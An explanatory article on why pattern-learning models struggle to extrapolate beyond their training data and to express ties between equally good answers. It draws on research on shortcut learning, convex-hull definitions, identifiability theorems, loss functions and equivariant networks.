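# Why models that learn patterns from data struggle to extrapolate and to express a tie between equal answers

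## What extrapolation and ties mean for a model that learns from data

Machine learning gets a computer to do a task by giving it examples instead of written rules. Image classifiers, some weather forecasting systems and the large language models behind chatbots all work like this. Models that learn this way have two common weaknesses. They can fail to extrapolate, meaning that they fail on inputs unlike the examples they learned from. And when several answers are equally good, they tend to blend them, or to return one with no sign that there were others. The two weaknesses may have a common cause. Knowing how people fit a model to data helps explain why, and why one might doubt it.

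### Fitting a model to examples

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training uses pairs of an input and its desired output to look for parameter values that make the function turn each input into its desired output. Freeborn (2026) describes this in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* for neural networks, which pass the input through layers of simple arithmetic.

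The adjustment relies on a loss function, which measures how wrong an output is. For numerical outputs, the loss is often the squared difference between the output and the right value. For labels, it is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right label. If that probability was 90%, the loss is about 0.1, and if it was 1%, the loss is about 4.6. To reduce the average loss over the training examples, training software takes a small batch of them, works out which way to change each parameter to lower the loss, changes all the parameters slightly, and repeats.

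Freeborn fitted a small network, with roughly 700 parameters, to 262,144 sample points from a hilly surface. The result was a patchwork of flat pieces that followed the hills closely where there were points.

Language models fit the same description, with text as both input and output. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows this with the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. Bhatia writes each solved puzzle as a "sentence" in a language of 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. The first 16 symbols in each sentence describe the starting board, and the rest record which tile moves. A model that learns to guess the next symbol therefore learns to guess the next move.

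Researchers check a fitted model on test data, which are examples held back from training. They normally split one pool of examples at random, so the test cases come from the training distribution, the range and frequency of cases from which the training data came. These cases are in-distribution. Cases that differ from the training data in a way one can state are out-of-distribution, and extrapolation means giving correct outputs for them.

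### Why fitting favours shortcuts

If an input feature correlates with the right answer in the training examples, using it lowers the average loss, whether or not it helps explain why the answer is right.

Chest X-rays are the classic case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on scans from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of the NIH scans. A model's score was the chance that it ranked a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A rule that ignored the image and used only the hospital system scored 0.861. The network trained on both systems scored 0.931 on new scans from those systems, but only 0.815 on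 scans from a third system in Indiana.

The network could have learned to recognise the hospital, since another network that the team trained for that purpose named the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai scans. The team also built artificial patient groups in which only the pneumonia rates differed. When both hospitals had equal rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, its score rose at the training hospitals, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though Zech and colleagues caution that they could not rule out other differences between hospitals. Moving to a new hospital significantly reduced performance in only three of five comparisons.

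*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many cases of this sort. A shortcut is a correlation that predicts the answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right. Networks that recognise cows on grassland can miss a cow on a beach, because grass predicted "cow" well in training.

In their clearest demonstration, a toy example, they trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. Every star was in the top right or bottom left of the image, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. At least three rules classify these images perfectly: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. People go by shape, but the network went by location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the team moved the objects around.

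This is a tie between explanations, where two or more rules fit the training data equally well but disagree elsewhere. More images of the same sort would not have broken the tie, and a general proof shows that data cannot be used to choose between rules that give the same answers on that data. Inductive bias breaks the tie. It is whatever in a model's design or training leads it to learn one of the fitting rules rather than another. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have used location.

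Geirhos and colleagues also argue that larger data sets do not remove shortcuts by themselves, which seems right. Cows mostly stand on grass whether a collection has a thousand photographs or a billion. A bigger collection helps to the extent that it contains unusual cases. The preference for local cues over whole shapes, which Geirhos and colleagues discuss at length, has lasted. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, reports a September 2026 study in which more than 200 networks did worse than people at recognising objects from overall shape alone.

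### Four senses of "beyond the data"

The Indiana scans were new in one respect, the hospital, and ordinary in most others. People who argue about extrapolation often have different respects in mind:

- A wider range. A model learns from days between 0 and 30 degrees and then meets one of 45.
- Greater length or size. A model learns to add five-digit numbers and then gets numbers with twenty digits.
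- A new combination of known parts. The training photographs contain plenty of cows and plenty of beaches, but no cow on a beach.
- A new kind of problem. A model that has only seen sums has to find a proof, or play a game whose rules nobody had written down before.

Success in one of these implies little about the others. For example, a model could add twenty-digit numbers perfectly and still be unable to work through a proof.

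One exact definition that might replace this list comes from geometry. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. In a plane, it is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around pins at those points. By the textbook definition, a model interpolates when a new input falls inside the convex hull of its training inputs and extrapolates when the input falls outside.

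Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that this definition is useless for most modern data. A point lies outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training point in even one direction, and an image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point with 784 coordinates, so it has many directions in which to be extreme. They cite a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about N points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands in the hull tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. At d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion points.

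Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images, which are not spread evenly through a ball. They used a trained network that represents each picture in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as 512 numbers, and kept a random few of those numbers. When they kept 10, 90% of the test pictures fell inside the hull of a million training pictures. When they kept 20, 26% did, and when they kept 30, 1% did. Such networks classify ordinary test pictures well, so a picture cannot be hard to classify simply because it is outside the hull. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that high-dimensional data require extrapolation in this sense even when test and training cases come from the same distribution.

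Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but not the conclusion drawn from it. If training points sit at the two ends of an arc and test points sit along it, the test points are between the training points when measured along the arc, but the straight line joining the ends misses all of them. A network's internal numbers may trace out something like that arc. To test this, Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of several image classifiers and checked that the classifiers still worked from the compressed version. Eight numbers were enough, sometimes four, and in that smaller space most test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

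Balestriero and colleagues warned about this kind of compression. They used eight standard methods to reduce the corners of a high-dimensional cube to two dimensions. No corner of the cube lies in the hull of the others, but none of the methods preserved this property. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check partly addresses the concern, because it showed that the compressed numbers kept the information the classifier needed. Still, whether an input counts as "inside" the hull depends on the coordinates used to measure it.

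The two sides agree on what matters most here, since Bonnasse-Gahot also found that hull membership was a poor guide to accuracy and that closeness to training examples was a better one. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) gives the hull more weight and cites evidence that both people and models err more outside it, but it too denies that everything outside is out-of-distribution. When nearly every input is outside the hull, being outside does not distinguish hard inputs from easy ones.

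*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) distinguishes inputs that are only outside the convex hull of the training data from those that are also outside the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space in which the data lie. If every training photograph is grey, a colour photograph is outside that space because it varies in a direction in which the training data never varied. This distinction captures part of what people mean by a new kind of problem, but hardly all of it. For most purposes, it is still necessary to state how an input is new.

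### Ties, and what a model can do with them

Two or more answers can tie in three different ways: they can be equally correct, equally probable or equally preferred. The equation x² = 9 has two correct answers, 3 and −3, and a full answer gives both. If a tossed coin is hidden under a cup, only one of heads and tails is correct, but the evidence makes them equally probable. A diner who likes the soup and the salad equally is not missing any evidence and has no reason to choose one over the other.

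When several answers tie, a model can output their average, one of them, a list of them all, a probability for each, or a statement that they are equal. Only the last three convey the tie.

Which response is best depends on the case. Averaging is sensible when the candidates are close together and the values in between make sense. For example, if tomorrow's high will be either 10 or 12 degrees, a forecast of 11 will be off by only one degree. Averaging fails for a driver who can pass a tree on the left or on the right, because the middle path hits the tree. For x² = 9 it gives 0, which is wrong. Picking one answer is often what the user wants, as when someone asks for a name for a cat. But picking one without mentioning the other does harm when the person relying on the answer needs to know that there was an alternative, as a doctor does when a scan fits two diseases equally well. Listing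 the answers without their probabilities can also omit useful information. For a coin toss, "heads or tails" leaves out that the odds are even.

### The sequence 1, 2, 4

More than one rule can fit all the data. For the numbers 1, 2, 4, the next number is 8 if the rule is doubling, but 7 if the rule is to add 1, then 2, then 3.

Suppose a model has seen this sequence many times, followed by 8 half the time and by 7 the other half. Training with squared loss pushes its output towards 7.5, because the average has the lowest expected squared error, but 7.5 fits neither rule. A language model would more likely learn to give "8" and "7" a probability of about one half each, which represents the tie accurately. However, the user normally sees only the one symbol that the software then draws, and an answer of "8" doesn't show that "7" was equally likely.

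Now suppose instead that the model has seen only the three numbers and has to continue the sequence by itself. The two rules differ only slightly at the fourth term, but by the tenth, doubling gives 512 and the other rule gives 46. If the model settled on the wrong rule, its errors will grow as it continues, and nothing in the first three terms could have revealed the mistake. Many people would say 8 straight away, but that preference comes from their familiarity with doubling, not from the three numbers.

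So the two problems plausibly share a cause. When the data support more than one rule or answer, the model's inductive bias determines which one it uses, and the output doesn't show that there were alternatives. The model can then fail to extrapolate if the choice was between rules, and it hides a tie if the choice was between equal answers.

The match is far from complete, however. The model that saw 8 and 7 equally often had a tie well inside its data, and more examples would only have confirmed it. A model can also fail on long inputs when the rule is unambiguous. In a 2025 post, *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus relays a finding by Apple researchers that giving language models the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving stacked discs between pegs, did not improve their performance. If that is right, the models had trouble carrying out a rule, not choosing one.

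### Where the dispute began

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued longer than almost anyone that models that learn patterns from data struggle to extrapolate, starting with his work on English verbs. In the early 1990s, some researchers wanted a single neural network to learn the past tense of both irregular verbs (sing, sang) and regular ones (walk, walked) by their similarity to verbs it had seen. Marcus and the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that similarity could account for the irregular verbs but that the regular ones needed a rule, because people add "-ed" even to verbs that resemble nothing they have heard, as in Pinker's example that Yeltsin "outgorbacheved" Gorbachev.

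Marcus then trained small networks himself and reported in 1998 that they failed on simple problems far from the training examples. His underlying complaint, he told the computing magazine CACM in an interview, is that "approximating a function is not the same thing as learning a function."

The diagnosis has hardly changed since. In a 2024 post, *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Marcus calls machine learning "lousy at outliers" and treats this as the field's central weakness. In early 2026, in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, Marcus still counted reasoning among the core problems of language models. That November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of code, and Williams (2026) reports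 in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gives much of the credit to months of guidance from Alpöge, the proof language Lean and its huge library of formalised mathematics. Marcus doubts that the success will carry over to medicine and business, because they have nothing comparable.

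That may be so, but it is a narrower claim than the one from 1998. Marcus also uses "outlier" broadly, applying it to an invented verb, an overturned lorry that confused a driverless car, and the multiplication of large numbers. The verb and the lorry combine familiar things in an unfamiliar way, while the multiplication is difficult mainly because of its length. A model might overcome one kind of difficulty and not the other, and the 1998 networks, which had a single hidden layer, are weak evidence about which kind a modern system can overcome.

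## What mathematics proves about extrapolation

The two rules for 1, 2, 4 agreed exactly on all three numbers, so studying those numbers could not show which rule was right. With real data, rival rules usually disagree slightly even on the training inputs. Enough data can sometimes reveal the wrong rule, depending on how large the disagreement is compared with the noise in the measurements. A theorem from 2026 makes this relationship exact.

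### When data cannot choose between two rules

Suppose that one of two known processes produced the training data, and that all the training inputs lie in a limited range, the training window. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, prove a limit on how reliably anyone can tell from the data which process it was. The limit depends on three numbers:

- ε is the most by which the two processes differ on the window, as a root mean square (square the differences, average them and take the square root).
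- n is the number of training examples.
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each measured output.

A method that always names the first process is always right when that process is true and always wrong when the second is, so a fair score is the method's success rate in the worse of the two cases. The theorem is that no method can score above Φ(√n·ε / 2σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below z.

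With n = 100, ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the number in the brackets is 0.5, so the ceiling is Φ(0.5), or about 69%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With 10,000 examples, the number in the brackets is 5 and the ceiling is practically 100%, so the theorem no longer rules anything out. Halving ε quadruples the data needed to reach the same ceiling. If the processes agree exactly on the window, the ceiling stays at 50% however much data there is.

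The proof starts from the fact that a method's worse score cannot exceed the average of its two scores. For a fixed set of inputs, each of the two processes gives a list of outputs, and noise with the same distribution is added to both lists. The best possible method picks the list nearer to the data and succeeds with probability Φ(d/2σ), where d is the distance between the lists. That distance is typically at most √n·ε, and averaging over the possible inputs yields the result. Aguilar and colleagues note that the inequality is classical and that their contribution is applying it to extrapolation.

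"No method" includes the usual checks, because held-out test data and the folds in cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest) come from the same window. Data from just outside the window does help. If the processes separate at a rate of r per unit of distance past the edge, they differ by ε on a strip √3·ε/r wide. With ε = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the strip is 0.17 units wide. In 300 trials on data from a sine wave, cross-validation picked the right one of four candidate sets of input features 81.3% of the time, while validation on a strip past the edge picked it every time.

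Both processes here can be smooth and simple, so this result avoids the standard objection to an older and more famous result of this kind, the "no free lunch" theorem. That theorem concerns performance averaged over every conceivable target, and the objection is that the average is irrelevant because real targets are smooth and fairly simple.

### A sine wave and its double

Aguilar and colleagues' main example is the sine function and the polynomial x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880. The root-mean-square difference between the two is about 0.0016 from −π to π and about 230 from π to 3π. At 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

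Two identical networks were trained on noiseless values of the sine between −π and π. One received x as input and the other received the pair (sin x, cos x). Both were then tested between π and 3π, outside the training range. The errors are percentages of the average size of the true values.

| Input to the network | Error in the window | Error outside, if the truth is the sine | Error outside, if the truth is the polynomial |
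|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3% | 155.9% | 100.6% |
| (sin x, cos x) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.8% |

The pair (sin x, cos x) is a point on a circle, and it returns to the same place each time x grows by 2π, so every test input lands where there was training data. This works very well if the true function is a wave. But if it is the polynomial, the second network is about as wrong as the first, because a wave between −1 and 1 is tiny compared with values in the hundreds. Both networks had the same error in the window, so their fit there could not have revealed the problem.

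The first network, however, failed because its inductive bias did not favour waves. The theorem does not explain this failure. The experiment had no noise, so the ceiling was 100% and the data were enough, in principle, to identify the sine.

A bias towards waves can also come from earlier training. TimesFM, a forecasting model already trained on many time series, continued the sine from its raw values with an error of 8.9%. When Aguilar and colleagues gave it values from the polynomial, it continued those as a sine too, with an error of 99.8%.

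A model given good inputs can still fail to extrapolate. To learn x² from values of x between 1 and 2, one can take logarithms of both x and the output, which turns the curve into a straight line. A straight-line fit to the logarithms had an error of 3.2% for x between 2 and 10. A neural network using the same logarithms had an error of 83.3%, because nothing made it continue the line. Aguilar and colleagues found a similar pattern in chemistry, exoplanet orbits, gene detection and tumour images. In the tumour images, correcting for each hospital's staining raised a classifier's ranking score at a new hospital from 0.754 to 0.984.

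A nearly right assumption can also look better than the right one. In a test with several wave-like inputs, features whose frequencies were off by 10% gave a lower error inside the window than the correct features (0.004 against 0.008), but an error about 30 times higher outside it.

### What networks do past the edge

A network's design and training must determine its predictions outside the window if the data do not. For some networks, researchers have proved theorems about these predictions.

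The best-understood networks use the ReLU, a unit that passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. The output of such a network forms a surface made of flat pieces, like Freeborn's hilly surface, and the outermost pieces extend forever. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that a ReLU network's output approaches a straight line along any direction from the origin. At distance t, its slope is within about 1/t of the final slope. The proof covers two-layer networks in the idealised limit of infinite width and infinitely small training steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training data almost perfectly (R² above 0.99), and the predictions often began to straighten right at the edge of the data.

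This works badly for most curves. A network that has learned x² between −3 and 3 will continue from x = 3 at a slope of about 6. It predicts roughly 27 at x = 6 instead of 36, and about 1,200 at x = 200 instead of 40,000. But it is exactly right for straight lines. Xu and colleagues also proved that if the target is linear and the training data extend in every direction from the origin, the network converges to the target everywhere as the data grow. When the training data missed some directions, because one input was constant or some inputs were always positive, the errors outside the data were much larger. Xu and colleagues connect this to shortcuts. If camels appear only in deserts, some directions, such as camels on grass, are missing from the data.

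*Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) shows that networks built from tanh or sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, approach a constant exponentially fast as inputs move away from the training data.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that the predictions of much larger networks, including ones built from ReLUs, moved towards a constant as images or texts became less like the training data. This constant was usually close to the best constant guess, which is the output with the lowest average training loss for a model that ignores its input. With squared loss it is the average label, and with cross-entropy it is the frequency of each label.

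They trained on eight data sets and tested on altered or unfamiliar versions of each:

- small photographs (CIFAR10), with noise and other corruptions
- larger photographs (ImageNet), replaced by sketches and artistic renditions
- product photographs (OfficeHome), replaced by clip art and other styles
- skin lesions, from patients in other countries
- faces, with blur
- living things, with new subtypes in each class
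- objects, also with new subtypes
- Amazon reviews, from other users

Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, and after training these weights mostly amplify the few directions in which the training examples vary. Unfamiliar inputs match those directions less well, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer. This leaves the biases, which are constants that each layer adds whatever the input. Kang and colleagues found that when only these constants were left, the networks' output was close to the best constant guess. They also proved that a version of this shrinking occurs in simplified deep ReLU networks.

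Predictions don't always move toward the constant. When Kang and colleagues altered images of digits to fool the classifier, the images produced larger signals and the predictions moved away from the constant. The same happened when a network trained to estimate age from faces was given images with speckled noise. Its age estimates rose as the noise increased, and Kang and colleagues suspect that it treated the rough texture as wrinkles.

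The endless straight line and the drift to a constant concern different ways of leaving the data. Xu and colleagues scale up the numbers in an input without limit. Kang and colleagues' experiments change the pattern but keep the pixel values in the usual range, and their theory covers only inputs inside a ball of radius 1. The same network can show both behaviours. In a ReLU network without biases, an unfamiliar pattern can produce a very small output, and doubling every number in the input then exactly doubles that output, so the output still follows a straight line, but with a shallow slope.

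Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, also credit normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside a network to a standard size. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that in the infinite-width limit, ReLU networks without such a layer can produce outputs of any size, while a single one keeps the average output (over random starting weights) within a fixed bound at every input, however far from the data. But normalisation can't fully explain the drift, because Kang and colleagues saw similar shrinking in networks that had none. It also prevents the one kind of extrapolation that plain ReLU networks provably manage, because a bounded output cannot follow a straight line for ever.

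The difference matters for expressing indecision. If ten labels are equally common, a classifier that drifts to the best constant gives each a probability near 10%, which looks like uncertainty about the input. A ReLU classifier whose scores grow along a straight line can assign almost all the probability to one label, as Hein and colleagues showed in 2019. Even the near-equal probabilities of the first classifier come from the label frequencies in training, so they would be the same whether the picture was ambiguous or clear to a person.

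Kang and colleagues found a use for this drift towards constant predictions. They trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common labels, the best constant prediction for the reward of choosing any one label is −3.5, so a network whose predictions drift towards these constants will decline more often. On four of the data sets, the networks did decline more often, and they earned more reward on unfamiliar images than standard classifiers, which never declined.

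### Correlations and causes

So far the inputs have moved while the relation between input and output stayed the same. With shortcuts, that relation itself can change. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a small example in three equations, which one can read as being about a river. All quantities are departures from their averages:

- Rain X₁ varies with variance σ².
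- The river level is Y = X₁ + other influences, which also have variance σ².
- A gauge in the river reads X₂ = Y + an error with variance 1.

The task is to predict the level Y from rain, which is a cause of it, or from the gauge reading, which is an effect of it. The best multiplier for rain alone is 1 whatever σ² is, but the best multiplier for the gauge alone is σ²/(σ² + ½), which depends on the setting.

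| Setting | Best multiplier for rain | Best multiplier for the gauge |
|---|---|---|
| σ² = 20 | 1 | 0.98 |
| σ² = 10 | 1 | 0.95 |
| σ² = 0.1 | 1 | 0.17 |

If we train a model on both inputs where σ² = 10, the rule with the lowest loss is about 0.09 times the rain plus 0.91 times the gauge. Its average squared error is 0.91, whereas a rule that uses only rain has an error of 10. Training will therefore lead to a rule that relies mostly on the gauge, which is correct in that setting.

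In a calmer place where σ² = 0.1, the learned rule's error is 0.83 and the rain rule's is 0.1. If the gauge breaks and sticks at a million, the learned rule predicts a level above 900,000, while the rain rule is unaffected. The pneumonia model that relied on the hospital had the same problem as the learned rule.

The causal rule holds because Arjovsky and colleagues assume that the way rain affects the river stays the same, and that only the rain, the gauge and the amount of noise change. If someone builds a dam, the causal rule fails too. A causal relation is safer than a correlation only when the change happens somewhere else in the system, and one has to know or guess whether it does. The causal rule is also much less accurate in the familiar setting, so it is the worse choice if the setting never changes.

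Data from a single setting gives ordinary training no basis for choosing the rain over the gauge. Data from two settings does, because the gauge's multiplier changes between σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 while the rain's stays the same. The standard practice of shuffling the two data sets together discards this information. Arjovsky and colleagues built a training method that uses it, though how well such methods work has to be tested by experiment.

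A later paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), proves that any agent which does nearly as well as possible under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. If the agent does as well as possible, the model is exact. The theorem places no limit on what kind of system the agent is or how it learned, so it doesn't rule out pattern learners, although it is sometimes taken as bad news for them. A neural network that kept performing that well under all those changes would also have learned a causal model.

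### What the theorems leave open

The universal approximation theorem, which people who are optimistic about neural networks often cite, does not cover extrapolation. It guarantees that for any continuous function, any bounded region (including its edges) and any margin of error, some network stays within that margin of the function throughout the region. For example, some network matches x² to within 0.001 between −3 and 3, but the theorem does not limit what that network outputs at 4. It also does not guarantee that training will find that network.

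None of these results rules out extrapolation. A network with the right inductive bias can be correct at any distance from its data, and this has been proven for some tasks besides fitting straight lines. Xu and colleagues proved that a network operating on graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, can learn to find the largest number of links that any point has, in graphs of any size, if its last step takes a maximum instead of a sum and the training graphs are varied enough. In their experiments, a similar design also worked for finding shortest paths. The classic algorithm for that task repeatedly adds the length of a link to a known distance and keeps the smallest total. If the designer builds the step of keeping the smallest total into the network, the network only has to learn addition, which is linear.

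Rocha and colleagues separate two conditions for this kind of success. First, the network must be able to represent the target exactly. A ReLU network can represent |x|, which is two straight lines meeting at zero, and extrapolates it with almost no error, but it cannot represent x² exactly. Second, the data must reveal all of the target's structure. A ReLU network could represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but one trained on only three of them will not produce the other forty-seven.

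Another result does not rule out extrapolation, though it may seem to limit a model to blending its training examples. Pedro Domingos showed in 2020 that the output of any model trained by gradient descent, in the limit of very small steps, equals its output before training plus a weighted sum over the training examples. Each example's weight reflects how similar the new input is to that example. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the formula to the random batches and larger steps of real training, for networks with smooth units.

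However, two inputs are "similar" here if the same parameter changes would affect the model's outputs for both, and inputs that are far apart can still be similar in this sense. For example, a model with one parameter w that predicts y = w·x, trained on a few points of y = 2x with x below 10, will correctly predict 2,000 at x = 1,000. That prediction is also a weighted sum over the training examples. Guo and colleagues trace error mainly to parts of the target that the model's learned features cannot express, which is a more useful way to describe the problem.

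The theorem of Aguilar and colleagues applies only when the training window is the sole source of evidence. It does not apply to a system that can run its program on new cases or submit a proof to a checker, because that system gets information from outside the window. This is one reason why success in mathematics does not contradict the theorem.

### Two criteria for success

Dakhmouche and Gorji propose that a model extrapolates well when its building blocks are varied enough. They measure variety by the differential equations the blocks satisfy. A sine and a cosine count as the same kind of block because one is a shifted copy of the other, while a solution of a first-order equation is a different kind because it can't oscillate like a sine. They argue that a standard network repeats one kind of block and so can follow only a narrow set of functions outside the data.

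The evidence for this is thin. The proof that too little variety prevents extrapolation covers only blocks that all satisfy one simple linear equation, which tanh and sigmoid networks do not satisfy. In the experiments, combining sub-networks of different depths reduced the squared error outside the training data from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine curve, but increased it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on a tanh curve, which levels off much as a standard network does. On electricity data, the improvement was about 23% over the shortest test window and 1% over the longest.

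Under Rocha and colleagues' stricter criterion, a system generalises outside its training data only if its calculation has the same structure as the process that produced the data. A close approximation from fitting does not count. They apply the criterion to each output separately, and an output is limited by every fitted part that helped to compute it. One system that meets the criterion uses gradient descent to search for a logical program and then runs only the program. After training on the integers from 0 to 6, it worked on integers of any size. The criterion also explains why calculations with many steps are hard. Exact steps add no error however many there are, but an error of 0.0001 that doubles at each step exceeds 100 after twenty steps.

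This condition is hard to dispute if a model must be exactly right everywhere, but it is then close to a definition. It is too strong a condition for a model to be useful. The network with inputs (sin x, cos x) was a fitted approximation, and its error of 0.3% would be no worse a thousand cycles away. Rocha and colleagues would reply that its inputs never really left the training region, which is true, but the forecast would still be useful to someone who needed it.

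The two criteria also conflict. More varied building blocks are more likely to include the right form, but they also supply more wrong forms that fit the training window equally well. Requiring an exact match rules out the wrong forms, but only for someone who already knows the right one. Neither criterion gives a way to check the match from the training window alone, and where noise hides the difference between the candidates, Aguilar and colleagues' theorem implies that no such check exists.

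## What mathematics proves about ties

A model can fail to express a tie even when it has unlimited data about that exact input. The cause is sometimes the loss function and sometimes a model design that cannot produce a correct answer.

### What each loss does with a tie

Suppose the right output for some input is +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, and training can set the model's output to any number a. The average squared loss is p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)(1 + a)². Its slope is 2(a − (2p − 1)), so the loss is lowest at a = 2p − 1. When +1 and −1 are equally likely, the loss is lowest at 0, which is never right. An output of 0 has an average loss of 1, while always answering +1 or always answering −1 has an average loss of 2, so training pushes the model away from both right answers. The same averaging blurs a weather forecast when a storm could take either of two tracks.

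Absolute loss is the distance between the output and the right value. If the right value is +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, an output a between −1 and +1 has an average loss of 1 + (1 − 2p)a. At even odds the second term is zero, so every output in that range has the same average loss. The model's final output then depends on incidental factors such as its starting parameters.

For log loss, which is cross-entropy with two labels, the model outputs a probability q for +1. The average loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = p.

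| Loss | Best output if p = 50% | Best output if p = 51% | Best output if p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0 | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Absolute | anything from −1 to +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Log | 50% for each | 51% for +1 | 90% for +1 |

So training leads a classifier to represent this tie, such as the one between 8 and 7 as the next number after 1, 2, 4. But the probabilities don't show what kind of tie it is. A model learns 50/50 when both answers are correct and the training data give one of them at random, but it also learns 50/50 for the hidden coin.

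### Answers with several parts

Log loss is not enough if an answer has several parts and the model predicts each part separately. Suppose the right output is AB or BA, with equal odds. The first letter is A half the time and so is the second, so the model correctly learns 50/50 for each position. But if the software draws the two letters independently, it produces AA, AB, BA and BB equally often, and half of its answers are wrong. Longer answers make this worse. If two equally likely right answers have ten words each and differ in every word, independent draws produce one of them about 0.2% of the time.

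This happens in diffusion language models, which can fill in several missing words at once. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the example of a prompt whose answer is either Harry Potter or Star Wars. Filling in both words together can produce "Harry Wars". *ParallelBench* (2025) uses the example "New City", a mixture of New York and Mexico City. It also gives a lower bound on the gap between the model's distribution and the true one. How strongly the words depend on each other determines this bound, and training cannot reduce the gap below it. For AB and BA the bound is one bit, because the model gives each right answer half the probability it should have.

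Most language models avoid this problem because they predict one word after another. Once the first letter is A, the model can predict with certainty that the next is B.

### Why an equivariant model cannot choose

Some models, such as equivariant ones, cannot choose between tied answers, whatever loss they are trained with. The design of an equivariant model guarantees that transforming the input transforms the output in the matching way. Rotating a molecule, for example, also rotates the forces that the model predicts for its atoms. The model therefore needs less training data, because it doesn't have to learn every orientation separately.

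The stabiliser of an object is the set of transformations that leave it unchanged. For a square in a plane, these are four rotations (including rotation by zero degrees) and four reflections. A rectangle with unequal sides has only two of each, so it is less symmetric than the square.

An equivariant model f can return y for an input x only if y has at least the symmetry of x. In other words, every transformation in the stabiliser of x must leave y unchanged too. The proof takes two lines:

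1. If g leaves x unchanged, then gx = x, so f(gx) = f(x).
2. Since f is equivariant, f(gx) = g f(x). Therefore g f(x) = f(x), which means that g leaves the output unchanged.

Smidt, Geiger and Miller (2020), in *Finding symmetry-breaking Order Parameters with Euclidean Neural Networks*, give this proof and call the result Curie's principle. They also trained an equivariant network to deform a rectangle into a square, which it learned quickly. Another network failed to learn to deform a square into a rectangle, however long they trained it, because nothing about a square distinguishes one direction to stretch it from the other.

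Xie and Smidt (2024), in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*, apply the result to the double well, a standard example from physics. The task is to find the position x where the energy, (x² − 1)², is lowest. There are two such positions, x = 1 and x = −1, where the energy is 0. Swapping x and −x leaves the energy curve unchanged, so it must also leave the model's output unchanged. Only 0 equals its own negative, so the model must output 0, where the energy is 1, at the top of the hump between the wells.

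Squared loss also led to 0, but for a different reason, and in that case a different loss would have helped. In the double well, changing the loss or adding data makes no difference, because a network that is equivariant under reflection returns 0 even before training.

### When the law itself is asymmetric

An asymmetric outcome can also mean that the model is missing an input. Xie and Smidt explain this with magnets. When hot iron cools, small regions of it become magnetised, each in one direction. If the iron is in a strong magnetic field, the regions line up with the field. The law that governs the iron is then asymmetric because it favours one direction, and an equivariant model that doesn't receive the field as an input is the wrong model. Without a field, the law favours no direction, so all directions are equally valid. Each region takes one at random, which is symmetry breaking.

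If the law is asymmetric, training can find the missing asymmetry. Smidt and colleagues did this for the square by training some extra inputs along with the network's parameters. The trained inputs distinguished one direction from the other, which allowed the network to produce the rectangle.

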